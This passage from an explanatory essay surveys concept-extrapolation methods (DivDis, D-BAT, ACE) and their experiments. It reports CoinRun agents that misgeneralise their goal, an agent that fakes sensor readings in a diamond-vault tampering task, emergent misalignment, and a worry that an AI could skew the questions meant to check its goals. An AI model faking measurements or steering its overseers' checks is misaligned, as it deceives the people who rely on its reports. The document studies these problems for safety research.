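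Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022), in *Agree to Disagree*, developed a similar method, D-BAT, at about the same time. D-BAT trains one model in the usual way and then trains another, which has to fit the labelled data and disagree with the original model on the unlabelled data. The penalty on an unlabelled image is

−log( p₁(happy) p₂(sad) + p₁(sad) p₂(happy) ),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the original and new models assign. If both give "happy" a probability of 0.9, the expression in brackets is 0.18 and the penalty is about 1.7. If the new model lowers its probability to 0.1, the expression rises to 0.82 and the penalty falls to about 0.2.

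A worst-case argument justifies D-BAT. Many classifiers fit the labelled data, presumably including the correct one. So the original model's error on new images can be no larger than its disagreement on those images with the model that disagrees with it most while still fitting the labelled data. D-BAT tries to find that model. Pagliardini and colleagues also prove, for a simplified case with two equally predictive features, that if the original model uses only one of them, the best new model uses only the other. The proof requires unlabelled data in which the two features no longer predict the same label.

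### How often the features come apart

Aligned AI's own method is ACE (Algorithm for Concept Extrapolation), which was proprietary when the company tested it in 2023. Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025) published its loss function in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* and compared ACE with the two earlier methods.

The comparison depends on what they call the *mix rate*, the share of unlabelled examples on which the two concepts give different answers. Suppose only 10 of the 100 unlabelled faces carry the wrong word. A head that classifies by the face and one that classifies by the word agree on the other 90 images, so their mutual information is about 0.53 bits. DivDis penalises this correct pair and pushes the heads to disagree on images where face and word match. D-BAT penalises the pair on all 90 matching images.

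ACE asks the designer for a lower bound on the mix rate. For each kind of disagreement, such as "happy" from head 1 and "sad" from head 2, it ranks the unlabelled images by how close the heads already are to giving those answers. It takes the top k images, where k is the bound for that kind multiplied by the number of images, and adds the loss

−log p₁(happy) − log p₂(sad)

for those images only. It does the same with the answers swapped, and the heads may agree on all the other images. With a bound of 5% for each kind, ACE would select the five smiling faces marked "SAD" and the five frowning faces marked "HAPPY", and the correct pair would have no loss.

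The table gives the loss on the unlabelled images for a correct pair of heads that are always certain of their answers. Faces and words are evenly balanced.

| Method | 10% mixed | 50% mixed | 100% mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DivDis | 0.53 bits | 0 | 1 bit |
| D-BAT | Infinite | Infinite | 0 |
| ACE, total bound of 10% | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| ACE, total bound of 50% | Infinite | 0 | 0 |

In practice, designers give D-BAT's penalty a small weight so that the models don't have to reduce it to zero. But a designer who doesn't know the mix rate has no principled way to choose this weight.

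Training may not find the correct pair even when that pair has zero loss. Daniels and colleagues note that ordinary training also gives the correct pair the best possible score, yet it usually finds only one feature. A low bound in ACE is safe but does little to separate the heads. The researchers suggest trying a range of bounds and keeping the highest one that doesn't noticeably worsen the loss on held-out data. They used information about the test data to help set the cut-off, which they call somewhat ad hoc.

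### Which distinctions the data can reveal

Armstrong's images of one digit above another contain hundreds of features that predict the label. Unlabelled data reduce this number under Lee and colleagues' definition, which treats two classifiers as the same candidate if both give the same answers on every unlabelled example.

Suppose the unlabelled images are of four kinds: two zeros, two ones, a zero above a one, and a one above a zero. A classifier that uses the left curve of the top digit and one that uses its right curve always give the same answer, so they count as one candidate. The labels fix the answers for two zeros and two ones. If a classifier treats all images of one kind alike, only four candidates remain. The classifier can use the top digit, use the bottom digit, answer "one" if either digit is a one, or answer "one" only if both are.

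The labels exclude many other distinctions. The unlabelled images may also vary in brightness, but if both classes contain bright and dim images, a head that classified by brightness would misclassify some of the labelled images. The method therefore looks for distinctions among features that predict the label. This resembles Armstrong's restriction to value concepts, since an AI learning what "happy" means doesn't need to extend "bright".

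The resemblance is imperfect because a head can use an irrelevant feature to make an exception. Daniels and colleagues warn that heads may do well on the labelled data but disagree because of unrelated features. For example, if all the labelled photographs came from one camera and half the unlabelled ones came from another, a head could classify the first camera's photographs by the word and reverse its answer for the second camera's. If both cameras took equal numbers of each kind of image, this head would be statistically independent of a head that always goes by the word, so DivDis would not penalise it.

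Pagliardini and colleagues report a related weakness in D-BAT. If telling unlabelled from labelled data is easier than learning a new feature, the new model can disagree with the earlier one without learning anything useful. As with Goodman's "grue", the examples don't exclude such rules, and the outcome depends on which rules are simple for the network to learn.

None of the methods can separate features that always occur together in both sets. If everyone in both sets is human, "cheerful" and "cheerful human" are treated as one candidate. Adding unlabelled pictures of cheerful robots would separate them, without anyone having to decide yet whether the robots count.

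### What the image experiments found

Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of water birds and land birds. In the training images, every water bird was on water and every land bird was on land, so a classifier could label them correctly from the background alone. They measured each method's accuracy on the combination of bird and background where it did worst. An ordinary ensemble of two networks scored 34.8%. Using labels to pick the better network raised this to 36.0%. DivDis, with two heads, scored 82.4%.

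This comparison supports Armstrong's view that generating the right candidate matters more than choosing it, since choosing helped very little when both networks had learned the same thing. With only 4 labels from the new setting, DivDis also did better than two retraining methods that used 128. It was weaker on a dataset of celebrity faces, where it scored 55.0% on the hardest group. A rival method scored 81.1% on that group when it was tuned using labels for the hidden groups, and 40.6% when it was tuned without them.

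Pagliardini and colleagues trained models on digits whose colour and shape both revealed the answer, then tested them on digits with random colours. An ordinary model scored 12.3%, barely above chance, and the better of D-BAT's two models scored 90.2%. In a harder task, where chance was 50%, each image combined a digit with a car or a truck. D-BAT scored 73.3% when its unlabelled images came from the same source as the test images, but 58.0% when they showed things such as frogs and cats instead of cars and trucks. On photographs of 65 kinds of everyday object, D-BAT scored 51.1%, only slightly more than the ordinary model's 50.4%.

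Daniels and colleagues found that, in six tasks where the labelled data contained no exceptions, ACE did better than the earlier methods when its bound was correct and fairly close to the true mix rate. They also tested the methods on the original bird dataset, in which a few labelled birds appear on the wrong background. The table shows their results when the methods had only the bird labels.

| Method | Accuracy on birds | Accuracy on backgrounds | Birds, hardest group |
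|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.7% | 63.1% | 51.1% |
| D-BAT | 60.2% | 68.7% | 33.1% |
| DivDis | 91.0% | 72.9% | 67.7% |
| ACE, bound of 10% | 88.9% | 74.0% | 53.9% |
| ACE, bound of 50% | 92.8% | 90.7% | 70.9% |

ACE's clearest advantage over DivDis is that it found the background concept much more accurately. That concept wasn't the intended one in this task, but a designer who didn't know which reading was right would need usable versions of both. On the hardest group, DivDis and the better version of ACE differed by about as much as results varied between runs. With the lower bound, ACE did only slightly better than ordinary training.

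High average scores can hide a badly extended concept. On benchmarks for unfamiliar data, models that are more accurate on familiar data are often more accurate on new data too, so some researchers think misleading correlations are rare. *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* (2025) argues that this pattern often comes from averaging over very different examples. Its method finds coherent groups of examples for which the pattern doesn't hold. Transplant patients could be such a group for an AI that prevents deaths.

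*Scalable Ensemble Diversification for OOD Generalization and Detection* (2024) adapts D-BAT's approach in an attempt to do without separate unlabelled data, which would make it easier to use on large datasets. But when two features always occur together in training, the training examples alone can't show that one might occur without the other.

### The coin at the end of the level

The best-known test of the problem in an agent, rather than a classifier, uses a simple platform game called CoinRun. The agent starts on the left, avoids lava and monsters, and earns a reward for reaching a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained agents with the coin always at the right-hand end. When the coin was somewhere else, the agents could still play the game well but tended to pursue the wrong goal, ignoring the coin and running to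 the right.

Armstrong and colleagues repeated the experiment for *CoinRun* in 2023. They trained a standard agent on 100,000 levels with the coin at the right, then tested it on 50,000 levels with the coin in random places. For comparison, they tested a simple program that always moved or jumped to the right, which collected the coin in 55.50% of levels because the coin was often in its path. The standard agent collected it in 59.13%, and may have done slightly better because it avoided monsters and lava. In one level, the agent kept jumping against the right-hand wall with the coin visible behind it.

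The agent that used ACE also trained with the coin at the right. It then explored 50 of the new levels without receiving any reward and saved the images from the first 50 time steps of each. ACE compared these images with the rewarded and unrewarded situations from training and produced two candidate reward functions, which corresponded to "reach the right-hand end" and "get the coin".

A person could choose between the candidates by looking at one high-scoring image for each, which gives the agent one bit of information. The agent then trained for another 100,000 time steps in the new levels, using its own estimate of the chosen reward. It collected the coin in 71.70% of levels. A "prudent" version, which maximised the average of the two candidates without a person choosing between them, collected it in 65.42%.

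This shows that an agent can recover the intended goal from new observations and one answer. But the comparison with the standard agent is uneven, because only the ACE agents practised in the new levels. The agent that pursued the coin still missed it in more than a quarter of levels, and the score doesn't separate mistakes about the goal from deaths in the lava. It would help to know how often an agent trained on the true reward in the new levels gets the coin. The scores also can't be compared directly with those of Langosco and colleagues, who used a different baseline.

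### From images to language models

Daniels and colleagues also applied ACE to two small language models, with about 350 million and 1 billion parameters. The task was to detect tampering with measurements, such as readings from the sensors that report whether a diamond is still in its vault. The models were given trusted examples, in which the measurements were always accurate, and untrusted ones, in which an agent might have faked a good result. About 10% of the untrusted examples were fakes.

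"The diamond is safe" and "the sensors report that it is safe" fit the trusted examples equally well, as "clean air" and "low readings" did for the AI with the carbon dioxide sensors. The researchers knew that the agent would never tamper when the diamond was safe, so the two concepts could differ only when the readings were good and the diamond was missing. This was enough to identify which of ACE's heads had learned which concept, without anyone having to answer a question about a particular case.

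They scored each method by how reliably it ranked real successes above fakes. On the vault task, ACE came within 1% of the best method, which looks for measurements that contradict each other. On a set of generated stories, ACE clearly beat the simple baselines but did not beat the best method. ACE didn't use the measurements from the untrusted examples, so it might still work against an agent that never leaves contradictory measurements.

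Larger language models raise a similar problem when developers train them further. In emergent misalignment, a model trained on narrow bad examples, such as insecure computer code, starts to behave harmfully on unrelated subjects. The examples fit both "write insecure code" and "behave badly". In *Selective Generalization*, Azarbal, Clarke and colleagues (2025) compared seven methods that use a limited amount of alignment data to prevent such unwanted generalisation, and found a consistent trade-off between gaining the new capability and keeping the model aligned. These methods try to steer the model towards one extension during training, rather than setting out several for someone to compare.

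### What small tests can show about human values

Armstrong told AXRP that he uses images because they were the simplest non-trivial case in which to develop a theory, and because nobody is in danger if a classifier fails. He doesn't expect to build up from image classification to alignment. If he ever trusted a method with a powerful AI, he said, it would be because such work had produced a solid theory, not because the method had succeeded on images. He learned that fairly standard training methods can generate several extensions, which had not been clear in advance.

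The tests give good evidence that ordinary training can settle on one reading without any sign of doubt, and that unlabelled data can expose the alternative. They give less evidence about human values, partly because the researchers always knew the right answer. The researchers could score each method because they had decided that the task was about birds rather than backgrounds, but nobody has a known answer to whether a cheerful person with no memory of yesterday is happy.

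The researchers could also produce as many mixed cases as they needed by writing "SAD" on pictures of smiling faces. Nobody can photograph a society in which happiness and continuity of experience no longer occur together, but an AI with a good world-model might imagine one, and its imagined cases could then serve as unlabelled data. The image tests don't address whether those cases would be accurate enough.

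There were also few candidates. Two heads are enough for faces and words, but happiness involves friends, health, freedom, hormones and much else. With 10 features that could each vary independently of the others, there would be 10 candidates that rely on one feature and 1,013 that require a combination of two or more.

### Combining candidates without asking

If nobody has chosen between the candidates, an AI can try to satisfy all of them. Suppose it has a budget of 100. A unit of happiness costs 1 and a video of a happy person costs 0.001. R₁ counts units of happiness and R₂ counts videos. If the AI spends h on happiness, then

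R₁ = h and R₂ = (100 − h) / 0.001 = 1,000(100 − h).

An AI that maximised R₁ + R₂ would buy only videos, because each unit of money buys 1,000 of them. Armstrong has suggested maximising log R₁ + log R₂ instead. The logarithm makes each extra unit count for less, and the sum becomes

log h + log(100 − h) + log 1,000.

The price of videos now appears only in a constant, so it doesn't affect the decision. The sum is highest at h = 50, and the AI spends 50 on each.

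Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proposed inverse reward design in 2017. It treats the reward function a designer wrote as evidence of what the designer wanted in the training environment, not as a definition for every environment. Suppose a designer sets rewards for a robot that will cross grass and dirt, without thinking of lava. Many reward functions would have led to the same good behaviour on grass and dirt, and some of them give lava a very low reward. The robot samples these functions, scores each route by the lowest reward any of them gives it, and takes the route with the highest score, so it goes around the lava.

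Applied to the budget, this worst-case rule maximises the smaller of R₁ and R₂. They are equal when h is about 99.9.

| What the AI maximises | Units of happiness | Videos |
|---|---|---|
| R₁ + R₂ | 0 | 100,000 |
| log R₁ + log R₂ | 50 | 50,000 |
| The smaller of R₁ and R₂ | 99.9 | 99.9 |

The worst-case rule looks best here, but that depends on the units. If R₁ counted millionths of a unit of happiness, the AI would spend about 0.1 on happiness and 99.9 on videos. Changing the units does not affect the logarithmic rule.

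But the logarithmic rule's result depends on where the counting starts. Suppose R₁ also includes 1,000 units of happiness that exist whatever the AI does. The AI then maximises log(1,000 + h) + log(100 − h), apart from the constant. Extra happiness adds little to the logarithm of a large total, while the first videos add a great deal, so the AI spends the whole budget on videos. To avoid this, a designer would have to count only what the AI's budget adds, which is easy in this example but harder when an AI affects the whole world.

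The number of candidates also matters. If the AI gives R₁ a weight of p and R₂ a weight of 1 − p, it spends 100p on happiness under the logarithmic rule. If it gave equal weights to ten candidates, nine of which are satisfied by some kind of video, happiness would get only 10. The weights therefore act as shares of the budget, and the AI needs some reason for choosing them.

The worst-case rule does not need weights, but it allows any single candidate to block an option. If one candidate scores happiness as bad, any spending on happiness lowers the worst score. The logarithmic rule also fails when two candidates are exact opposites, because one of them will be negative and have no logarithm. Filan said on AXRP that an AI would have to filter out crazy extensions before combining the rest, and Armstrong agreed.

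The prudent agent in CoinRun could use a plain average because neither of these problems arose. Each candidate reward was worth at most one point per level, so neither could dominate the other. The agent could also often earn both rewards by collecting the coin and then going to the right.

### Asking people

Asking a person to choose worked well in the experiments, but Armstrong told AXRP that it is a stopgap for current systems, which are much less capable than people. He doesn't think it will ultimately work. Idealised human feedback, one of his alternatives, would itself require extrapolation.

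He thinks choosing is the smaller part of the task. Once an AI hesitates between real happy people and videos of them, he said, "most of the battle is already won". If each yes-or-no answer rules out half the candidates, 10 answers are enough to choose among about 1,000, and 20 among about a million. But no number of answers can select a goal that isn't among the candidates. If the CoinRun agent's only candidates had been "go right" and "avoid monsters", a person choosing between them could not have told it about the coin.

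This argument assumes that people can understand the candidates well enough to answer. Lee and colleagues made this easy in one test by highlighting the part of an image that each head relied on. A person could see that one head used the digit and the other used the car or truck, and could choose between them by looking at a single training image, without labelling any new ones.

Byrnes, commenting on Armstrong's work, was cautiously optimistic that an AI could generate several hypotheses and detect when they conflict. He was much more confused about what should happen next. In a future AI, two inscrutable, complicated concepts might stop coinciding, and he did not know how to write a program that would ask a person about this, because there may be no pictures to show them.

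Suppose an AI manages a man's savings, and one of its internal concepts has always been present when he was secure. A new kind of contract then splits the concept in two, and no human word fits either part. Showing him the numbers inside the network would not help him choose between the parts. The AI could describe situations in which they differ, but someone has to select and word those descriptions, and his answer may depend on which details they include.

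Byrnes considered using the AI's own intelligence for this. If the AI wanted to learn what the man really wants, it would look for the situations and descriptions that best revealed it. Byrnes worries that the question would then stop being a safety check on that part of the AI's motivation. If the AI has extended "what the man really wants" badly, it will choose its questions and interpret the man's answers according to the same mistaken concept.
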